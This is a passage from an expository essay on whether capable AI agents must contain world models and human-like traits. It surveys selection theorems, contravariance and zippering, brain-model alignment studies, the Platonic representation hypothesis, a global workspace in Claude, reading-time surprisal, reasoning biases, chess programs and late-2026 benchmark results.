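A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1, because each try takes two steps (getting to the switch and using it, then seeing the outcome) and the button press adds one. The table gives the bound for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Depth, *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 51 (25 tries) | 0.11 |
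| 201 (100 tries) | 0.05 |

The bound is useless at *n* = 2, since a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but it is fairly tight at *n* = 201. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 2,001 still reveals P to within 0.05.

Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the bound at *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, or three times that probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

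### Why immediate goals are different

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent has to reach every goal by the next step, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the size of the probability of any particular outcome. For example, an agent that wants a door to be open at the next step only has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open it. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The proof considers a world in which the choice of action does not affect the probability of any outcome. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so no choice can reveal them.

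A robot that only reacts to what is in front of it may therefore have no world model, as Brooks thought. His claim fails if he extends it to agents that reliably achieve long sequences of goals. The theorem still allows his way of building robots, because it concerns the information an agent contains, not how the agent works. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses its world model to plan, or that the model is in a separate part of the agent. A table like Block's that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The same is true of a collection of Brooks's parallel parts, if together they choose actions well enough.

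Richens and colleagues also tried their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned an explicit world model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and used it to choose their actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices even when the agent falls short of the theorem's standard. Because these agents were built to learn a model, it is not evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

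Adapting to new environments also requires different knowledge from pursuing new goals. Suppose smoke and the sound of an alarm always occur at the same moment. An agent that only receives new goals in this environment can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if someone takes the battery out of the alarm, the agent needs to know which is the cause. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar environments, so this earlier theorem may apply to it more directly.

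### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

An agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would succeed half the time whatever P was, and its choices would reveal nothing. Since no agent can succeed more than all of the time, its failure rate would never exceed 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The error after N tries is then at most

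√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, this is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Acting at random can hide some of an agent's knowledge, but the agent still needs that knowledge.

The result also holds for an agent that can't see the state, though the reason makes it less impressive. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can move at random and will eventually have tried the switch as often as it needs to. Its only real decision is which button to press first, and it must know P to make that decision well. It may then achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve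 its goals quickly.

His other improvement is to simplify the goals. The original ones allow a huge number of sequences, since ten tries can turn out in 1,024 ways. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as one success or three failures in a row. Suppose an optimal agent would rather aim for one success than for three failures in a row, but would rather aim for two failures in a row than for one success. The first preference means that P is at least (1 − P)³, and the second that P is at most (1 − P)². These two choices narrow P to between about 0.32 and 0.38.

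### Average regret and betting

Richens and colleagues' guarantee requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal used in the proof. If it fails completely at any of them, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Nayebi's result requires only low average regret over a range of tests, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable performance. This condition is much closer to how researchers judge real systems.

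Each of his tests asks whether the agent would observe a certain event if it took certain actions. The agent bets yes or no, possibly at random, and wins if it is right. Its regret on the test is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

where *w* is the probability that it makes the worse bet and *m* is the distance between the event's probability and one half. If the event has a probability of 0.9, then *m* is 0.4. An agent that makes the wrong bet one time in five wins 74% of the time instead of 90%, so its regret is 0.18. If the event has a probability of 0.51, making the wrong bet every time costs only 0.04.

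An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about most clear-cut cases, but it can be ignorant of close ones. This is a weak kind of world model, because an agent that bets on rain whether the chance is 70% or 90% reveals only that rain is more likely than not. To find the actual probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers betting on rain to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% lottery thinks the chance of rain is about 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

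Nayebi's tests also avoid the oddity in Cifuentes's result, because they concern what the agent will observe. They don't require an agent in the dark to know anything about states it could never tell apart.

### Why capable agents need memory

A robot could be in either of two corridors that look exactly alike. Walking forward leads to its charger with a probability of 0.9 in one corridor and 0.1 in the other. The robot can tell which corridor it is in only by remembering whether it turned left or right on the way.

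Suppose a robot has to bet for or against a charger in each of two corridors. Betting on the charger wins 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% in the other, and betting against it does the reverse. If the robot's memory is the same in both corridors, it has to follow the same betting strategy in both, so it wins 50% of the time on average, whether it always makes the same bet or mixes the two at random. The best possible agent wins 90% in both, so the robot's average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. If a tenth of its tests were like this, its regret across all of them would be at least 0.044. A robot with less regret than that must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

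Nayebi proves the general version of this argument. When two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that can't tell them apart incurs regret on at least one of them. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can fail to distinguish such histories.

Nayebi applies the argument to regimes, his term for lasting conditions that change the right answer to a question. A berry bush might be a good place to feed only when no predators are around, even if it looks the same either way. A capable animal's memory then has to distinguish the two regimes. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to emotions, since fear also persists after its cause is out of sight and affects many decisions at once. He compares only how they function and makes no claim about whether the agent feels anything.

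The theorem shows only that the agent's memory must differ between the regimes when the difference affects a clear-cut bet. A stored note reading "predators nearby" would meet that requirement without being unpleasant or hard to ignore, or having any other feature by which we recognise fear. A single variable that influences many decisions might be an efficient way to meet it, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs one. Some of the emotion concepts in Claude might track regimes, but that wouldn't make them necessary for intelligence.

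### When two agents' memories must match

Under stricter conditions, Nayebi can show that two agents' memories are alike:

- Both agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero.
- Whenever two histories differ in which clear-cut bets they call for, the tests include one on which the right bets are opposite.
- Neither agent's memory makes distinctions that no clear-cut bet depends on.

The memories then divide the histories in exactly the same way, though possibly under different labels. One robot might store "turned left" where the other stores "charger ahead". An observer could translate between the two sets of labels perfectly, at least for the histories the evaluation covers.

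People would fail the condition about unnecessary distinctions, because someone who has walked down the corridor may also remember its colour, a smell of paint and an embarrassing conversation. A robot could match the useful part of that memory without the rest. The theorem doesn't imply that a machine as capable as a person would remember what people remember.

Nayebi stresses that "necessity is task-relative", so what a capable agent must contain depends on which tasks it has to be capable of. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its tasks never test. If the robot never has to find its charger, it doesn't need to know which corridor it is in. An evaluation with several separate groups of tasks requires the agent to keep the information each group needs, and one with several regimes requires it to track those regimes.

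### The contravariance principle

The contravariance principle extends this idea from memories to the inner workings of neural networks. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that, for networks of a given size, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike they are. Similarly, many words fit a crossword clue for a four-letter river, but far fewer fit once the crossing words are filled in.

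Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns it into theorems about layered networks. Each unit in a layer calculates a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

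The same layer of two networks can be alike in a weak or a strong sense. In weak alignment, a linear formula (weighted sums plus constants) converts the layer's activity in one network into its activity in the other. In strong alignment, the activity of each unit in one network matches that of a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

Suppose two units in network A record an object's horizontal position, *x*, and its vertical position, *y*, while two units in network B record *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. The layers are weakly aligned, because each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, but they are not strongly aligned, because no unit in B records *x* or *y* by itself.

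The ReLU removes information from B that it preserves in A. For an object at (2, 3), A's units hold 2 and 3 before the ReLU, and B's hold 5 and −1. For an object at (1, 4), A's hold 1 and 4, and B's hold 5 and −3. The ReLU leaves A's numbers unchanged but turns B's into 5 and 0 for both objects, so no formula can convert B's output into A's.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units in the earlier layer that the task uses must be strongly aligned. A ReLU unit counts as used if its pre-activation takes both positive and negative values across the task's inputs and the next layer depends on its output.

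This gives a measure of task difficulty, the smallest number of used units with which a layer can solve the task to a given accuracy. If a task needs at least 600 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's units must match. An easy task that needs ten guarantees a match for only 1%. A version for approximate alignment guarantees a smaller share as the mismatch between the networks grows.

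### Zippering

That theorem assumes the networks are already alike at two successive layers. A further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the end. The name comes from an experiment in which Thobani and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. The copies' layers were nearly linearly related before each nonlinear step, became less alike after it, and came together again in the next layer, like the teeth of a zip.

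The proof works backwards from the final layer:

1. The two networks compute the same thing at the final layer, up to a linear formula.
2. Each of them builds that result by adding up the outputs of nonlinear units in the layer before.
3. If neither layer contains redundant units, there is almost always only one way to build the result, apart from the order and scale of the units. The units in the two earlier layers must therefore match.
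4. The same reasoning then applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input.

"Almost always" is needed because some combinations of units do nothing. For example, two ReLU units can pass on a number *t* unchanged, since max(*t*, 0) − max(−*t*, 0) = *t*. Networks with different do-nothing parts could produce the same outputs and still differ internally. Yamins and Nayebi show that most of these cases are impossible in networks without redundancy, and that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing any of the rest.

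But training doesn't choose parameters at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the special cases, though they leave the question for future work. They also don't know how close real networks and brains come to having no redundant units. They speculate that evolution favours brains without redundancy because they use less energy, and they expect trained networks to use a moderate or high share of the units in each layer. Their evidence for the latter is indirect. For example, larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. Researchers could measure the share by removing units until performance drops.

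Another difficulty is that, in the approximate version of zippering, a small mismatch at the final layer can grow at each step back. Suppose it could double at every layer of a network with 1,000 units per layer. With a final mismatch of 0.05 and a fairly strict standard for calling two units alike (0.9 on Yamins and Nayebi's scale), the theorem guarantees that about 74% of units match five layers back, but it guarantees nothing ten layers back. These figures are only illustrative. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the constants for real networks, so the guarantee could be strong or empty for the networks in use.

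Yamins and Nayebi rely on other researchers' experiments to show that the principle holds in practice. In one of the most relevant experiments, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, which process information over time, on tasks of varying difficulty. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their parameters less alike. This fits the theory well, since many sets of parameters can carry out the same computation. Language models have a different architecture, and Yamins and Nayebi find that individual units should match inside some components of these models but not in the main stream of information that connects the layers.

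Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and real brains is "probably inevitable" if both are minimal solutions to the same hard task. They want to explain the measured fit between models and brains, but their theorems can't show that a particular machine and a person meet that condition. There is no comparable proof for networks that learn different tasks in the same world.

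### From predictive structure to human-likeness

The selection theorems suggest that agents able to achieve long sequences of goals, whether human or machine, must have predictive information about the world. The theorems do not show that such agents must also have characteristic human errors, motives or upbringing.

The proofs give no reason to expect capable agents to make human errors, and sometimes count against it. Suppose a switch works 30% of the time and has just failed five times in a row. Someone who thinks it is now "due" to work will bet on success and win 30% of the time, when betting on failure would win 70% of the time. The regret is 0.57. An agent with low regret on such tests can't make this mistake often. It can still make human errors that add little regret, but the theorems don't require it to.

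Zippering doesn't prove that capable agents must make human-like errors either, because it starts from networks that already agree at the final layer. If a machine and a person mislabel different pictures, their final layers don't fully agree on those pictures, so the exact theorem doesn't apply. The theorem may explain why two systems that behave alike also work alike inside, but not why they behave alike.

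The proofs about world models do not require an agent to want anything for itself, because someone else gives it its goals. They do not require other agents to be present either. Richens and colleagues use simple navigation tasks for a single agent. They suggest that such tasks, in a world where failure could be fatal, might explain how planning and related abilities evolved without any special pressure from social life. This is speculation, though the solitary octopus is consistent with it.

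The theorem about world models applies however the agent was trained, so it doesn't support the claim that general intelligence has to develop through something like a childhood. It doesn't refute the claim either, since a childhood might still turn out to be the only practical way to acquire a good enough model.

The theorems don't require even some of the more intellectual human habits, such as asking what would have happened if one had acted differently. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and stop an equal number from recovering. An agent that knows both recovery rates exactly can't tell which is true. Nayebi proves that, in general, even perfect performance on his tests doesn't settle questions of this kind.

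The theorems therefore require more or less human-likeness depending on which tasks the definition of general intelligence includes. If a general intelligence has to do almost every cognitive task that a person can do, as in the definition Chen and colleagues start from, it must be able to predict how people will react to a joke or an insult. It might then represent people much as people represent each other, particularly if it has similar limits on memory and computation to theirs. If the definition requires only a wide range of tasks, an agent could meet it without a model of people.

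## Do more capable systems behave more like people?

If general intelligence requires a particular human trait, AI systems should acquire that trait as they become more capable, and keep it. If the trait is incidental, resemblance to people should eventually stop rising with capability. Researchers can now test these predictions by comparing hundreds of systems of different ability.

A trend in either direction would not be conclusive. A trait that is necessary for general intelligence only has to be present in systems above the cut-off, so a system below it could lose the trait without refuting the claim that it is necessary. And a better language model may resemble people more just because it imitates human writing better.

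### Brain scans and test scores

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with scans of people's brains as they looked at photographs. The image models received photographs, and the language models received captions. The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two systems treat the same items as similar. For example, if a brain responds similarly to a terrier and a spaniel but differently to a bus, a model that does the same scores higher.

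Models that did better on ordinary AI tests also fitted the brain better. The correlation was 0.89 among 36 language models and 0.53 among 594 image models, so test performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain fit among the language models but only 28% among the image models. Early improvements in performance came with larger improvements in fit than later ones.

Shen and colleagues followed some models through training and found that brain fit rose before test scores did. They suggest that brain-like patterns may be a necessary step towards higher ability. But one thing can come before another without being needed for it, as with crawling, which most babies do before they walk but some skip.

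Removing a model's resemblance to people is a better test. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models whose training made them worse at predicting people's brain activity. They handled language worse than comparison models that kept this predictive ability, and training to improve the predictions also improved language ability. These models evidently relied on something that also shows up in the brain. It may simply be information about words and grammar, which any system needs to handle language.

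Beyond a moderate size, making a language model larger seems to do less to improve its fit to human brain activity. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compares models from three families with the brain activity of nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters fitted the brain activity clearly worse than larger ones, but those with 3 billion did about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. The larger models in that range may be no more similar to the brain, or the scans may be too noisy to show that they are.

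### Image models that see differently

The best image models provide less support for convergence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared networks with recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. As accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, rose to about 70%, the best networks also became better at predicting the neurons' responses, and explained about half of the variation. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on a version of ImageNet, matched the monkey recordings no better than a small network from 2019.

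This contradicts Shen and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A correlation across all levels of accuracy can be positive even if the fit falls among the most accurate models. The two studies also used different brains, recordings and measures. Linsley and colleagues' trend lines follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, not the average ones.

They also asked people to mark the parts of pictures that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks fit the monkey neurons better. Training can therefore make a network see in a more human way, but training for accuracy alone no longer does this.

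The networks in that comparison differed in many respects besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of pictures. They measured neural fit, which is how well a network predicts the responses of neurons, and behavioural fit, which is whether it confuses the same objects as primates do. With C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations, their curves were

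behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16).

If computation rises from 10^19 to 10^21 operations, the predicted behavioural fit rises from 0.39 to 0.54, but the predicted neural fit rises only from 0.42 to 0.45 and never exceeds 0.48 with any amount of computation. The behavioural fit has no such limit, but halving its remaining gap to a perfect score takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

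In these networks, behaviour kept becoming more human-like after the underlying process had nearly stopped doing so. Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural fit levelled off, while Linsley and colleagues found that it declined, perhaps because their collection included more accurate networks trained on far more data. Neither result suggests that a network has to keep getting closer to a primate brain to recognise objects better.

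### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network represents a picture or a sentence as a pattern of internal activity. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that different models' patterns grow more alike as the models improve, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. Under this "Platonic representation hypothesis", the patterns converge because the models are approaching the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains also share this model of reality, larger and more competent models should fit brains better, as Shen and colleagues found.

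The evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance:

- Wider models have more units in each layer. With a limited number of test items, CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, and the score rises with width.
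- Deeper models have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models offer 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, a photograph of a dog went with a caption about a bridge. Any remaining similarity had to be due to chance. They repeated this many times, found the score τ that shuffled items rarely exceeded, and replaced the original score *s* with

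(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with zero if *s* was below τ. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA similarity to image models from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in similarity with size. But the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which takes the ten items closest to each item in one model and counts how many are also among the ten closest in the other. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours, whatever their width.

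Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree about which things are near each other but not about the distances. Similarly, two maps could agree about which villages are closest to a town but disagree about how far away they are.

Other researchers dispute this reading. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the CKA trend, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they use close neighbours or the whole set. Shen and colleagues also used CKA, so differences in width could have inflated their correlation of 0.89. The effect should be smaller with their thousands of pictures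 than with 1,024, but only a corrected analysis could show by how much.

Even well-measured convergence could have several explanations. The models may agree because they learned from photographs and text that people made. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would test what models can do with their representations.

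*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) limits the hypothesis in a different way. Language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were more alike in how they processed their input than in the later steps that produce an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score can come from shared architecture alone. The paper compares the models to mammals, since many species have similar cells for detecting edges but use what they see to plan very different actions.

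### A workspace inside Claude

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where it becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have something similar.

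The researchers first looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find general tendencies, they averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. Typically, about 25 patterns were active at a time, and together they accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

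In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was active. When the researchers replaced this with the pattern for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part.

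Suppressing the J-space also impaired the model's reasoning. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse on questions that required combining two facts silently. Anthropic says the model still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns that affect the model's output, so these patterns were likely to affect its reports too. But the search did not guarantee that the same patterns would be important for silent reasoning. The model probably couldn't have copied this arrangement directly from human writing, since text doesn't show how a brain shares information between its parts. A better explanation is that a shared format is useful in both brains and networks, because one process can store a result in it and many others can use that result.

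The resemblance is only partial. The theory relies on signals that loop back between brain regions, while Claude's J-space operates as information passes once through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also did not find clearly separate processors competing for access. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was under way. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they note that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

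Suppressing the J-space tests only whether Claude needs it. Claude lost much less of its ability at mathematical word problems when it could write out the steps, probably because the text then held what the workspace would have held. A system with good enough external memory might therefore need less of a workspace, or none.

### Reading times

People spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

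S = −log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives the word after reading what comes before. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model predicts language as people do, its surprisals should help to predict how long they look at each word.

For some years, better language models also predicted reading times better, but the trend then reversed. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. Within each family, every increase in size made the fit to reading times worse. The larger models were too good at predicting names, nouns and adjectives to match human reading times. A model trained on many texts about an obscure politician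 may predict the surname easily, but most readers will pause at it.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models' surprisal fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. That is roughly 20 times the number of words a child hears by adolescence, but modern models train on far more. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the explanation that larger models fit worse because they had seen the test passages, since the fit also declined with model size when the training text excluded those passages.

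In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that readers' eyes move on too quickly to be guided by a full understanding of the text. People first look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds on average, while a brain response associated with retrieving its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. Eye movements may therefore depend on simpler information, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. They found that these simple statistics matched reading times better than statistics about longer sequences did. Language models also matched reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions were closest to these simple statistics.

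If they are right, the larger models have moved away from a quick human guess, not from human understanding. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, provide some support for this. A model's usual prediction comes from its final layer, but they also extracted predictions from the layers before it. By this measure, larger models fitted human reading as well as smaller ones, or better. Earlier layers matched quick eye movements, and later ones matched slower responses. A larger model may pass through a human-like guess on its way to a better one. (Larger models also have more layers to choose from, so some of the improvement could be the lucky matching that Gröger and colleagues describe.)

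Shen and colleagues found that better models fit the brain more closely, while *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the opposite. This may be because Shen and colleagues compared brains with activity inside the models, while the other paper used the models' final predictions.

The decline isn't universal either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese language models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time, measured as the gain in log-likelihood (a measure of fit). Only figures in the same row are comparable.

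| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The largest model was the best predictor of reading times for the novel and the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Genre may explain this, but the readers and the amount of data also differed. The results show that even among small models, larger ones aren't always less human-like by this measure. These models are tiny compared with the leading systems of 2026, so the results don't show how well those systems would predict reading times.

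### Reasoning errors that appeared and vanished

A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. Many people would say the rice cooker costs $160, because they subtract 40 from 200. The right answer is $80, since the food processor then costs $120.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave language models 150 problems of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer, and 50 questions containing a false assumption, such as one asking where whales have their gills. They wrote new versions of the questions so that models couldn't just repeat answers from their training text.

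As the models improved, their errors first became more human-like and then became less common. Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the 150 problems. ChatGPT answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97%. GPT-3 also had some of the required ability, because it got 77.5% right after seeing 45 worked examples.

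The result is strong evidence that a capable system doesn't have to make these mistakes. This follows almost from the scoring alone, because a model that gets everything right can't share people's errors. On any test that people often get wrong, human-likeness will fall once machines do better than people. The result therefore implies nothing about traits that don't reduce accuracy, such as which things a system treats as similar.

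Newer models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4, but they have shown other human-like lapses. People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept sometimes became active in the J-space, though it almost never did without the instruction. This lapse may not mean much, since merely mentioning the concept could have a similar effect.

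### Chess with and without human games

It is hard to tell whether language models converge on human behaviour or imitate it, because they learn from human text. The two are easier to separate in chess programs. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network, such as whether a king is in danger and which side has the more valuable pieces. At successive stages of training, they tested whether a simple formula could recover each concept from the network's internal activity. Many concepts became recoverable as AlphaZero improved. It can't have copied them from people, so it converged on them independently, because any player has to do things like keep the king safe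 in order to win.

But AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players. In recorded games, people at first relied heavily on one opening move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later used a greater variety. AlphaZero began by trying many openings and gradually narrowed its choice. It therefore acquired human-like concepts without learning in the same order as people.

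McGrath and colleagues could only find concepts they already had names for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones. They identified patterns found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and the grandmasters became better at finding its moves in new positions. The study had only four players, and practice could explain part of their improvement, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had learned useful ideas that strong players lacked and could partly acquire.

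In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe Maia, a set of chess programs that imitate people. They trained networks similar to AlphaZero's on millions of online games between people, each to predict the moves of players at a certain level, including their mistakes. Maia predicted about half of these moves, more than the strong chess engines in the comparison did. The researchers left out the search through future moves that makes those engines strong, because people don't search that way.

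AlphaZero and Maia play chess with similar neural networks, but AlphaZero was trained to win and Maia was trained to predict human moves. Maia plays more like a person, though much less well than AlphaZero. AlphaZero seems to share with people mostly what helps to win games, while Maia also shares their blunders. A human trait in a language model could likewise be one that helps it perform well or one it only copied from people, and finding the trait isn't enough to tell which.

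### The uneven abilities of late-2026 systems

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its results on two tests illustrate how uneven such a system can be, and how quickly that can change.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected many errors and reduced the set to 43 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, or 42 of the 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two percentages come from different versions of the test, but corrections alone can't plausibly explain such a large rise.

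ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The best score by a leading model was about 0.5% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the information the model has in view.

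The first of those scores fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction of a strange intelligence, because a mathematician good enough to solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems would surely have little trouble with the games. The second score shows that much of the weakness was in how the model kept track of a long game, rather than in its ability to work out the rules. The improvement counts only if the added software is part of the system. Even then, a human-level score on the games doesn't show that Astra plays them as people do.

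Astra's training is not known to have included anything like a childhood. If it didn't, these results refute the claim that a machine needs a child-like upbringing to solve research-level mathematics or learn unfamiliar games. They would refute the claim that general intelligence needs one only if Astra were generally intelligent, which the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming. The results also don't settle Stefik and Price's concern, which was mainly about robust systems that learn from experience and work with people.

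A defender of upbringing could also say that Astra had one at second hand, since language models learn from text by people who were once children. That reply doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games, but AlphaZero mastered only a few board games. A far better test than either would be a single system that learned without human data and had a much wider range than Astra's two test results demonstrate.
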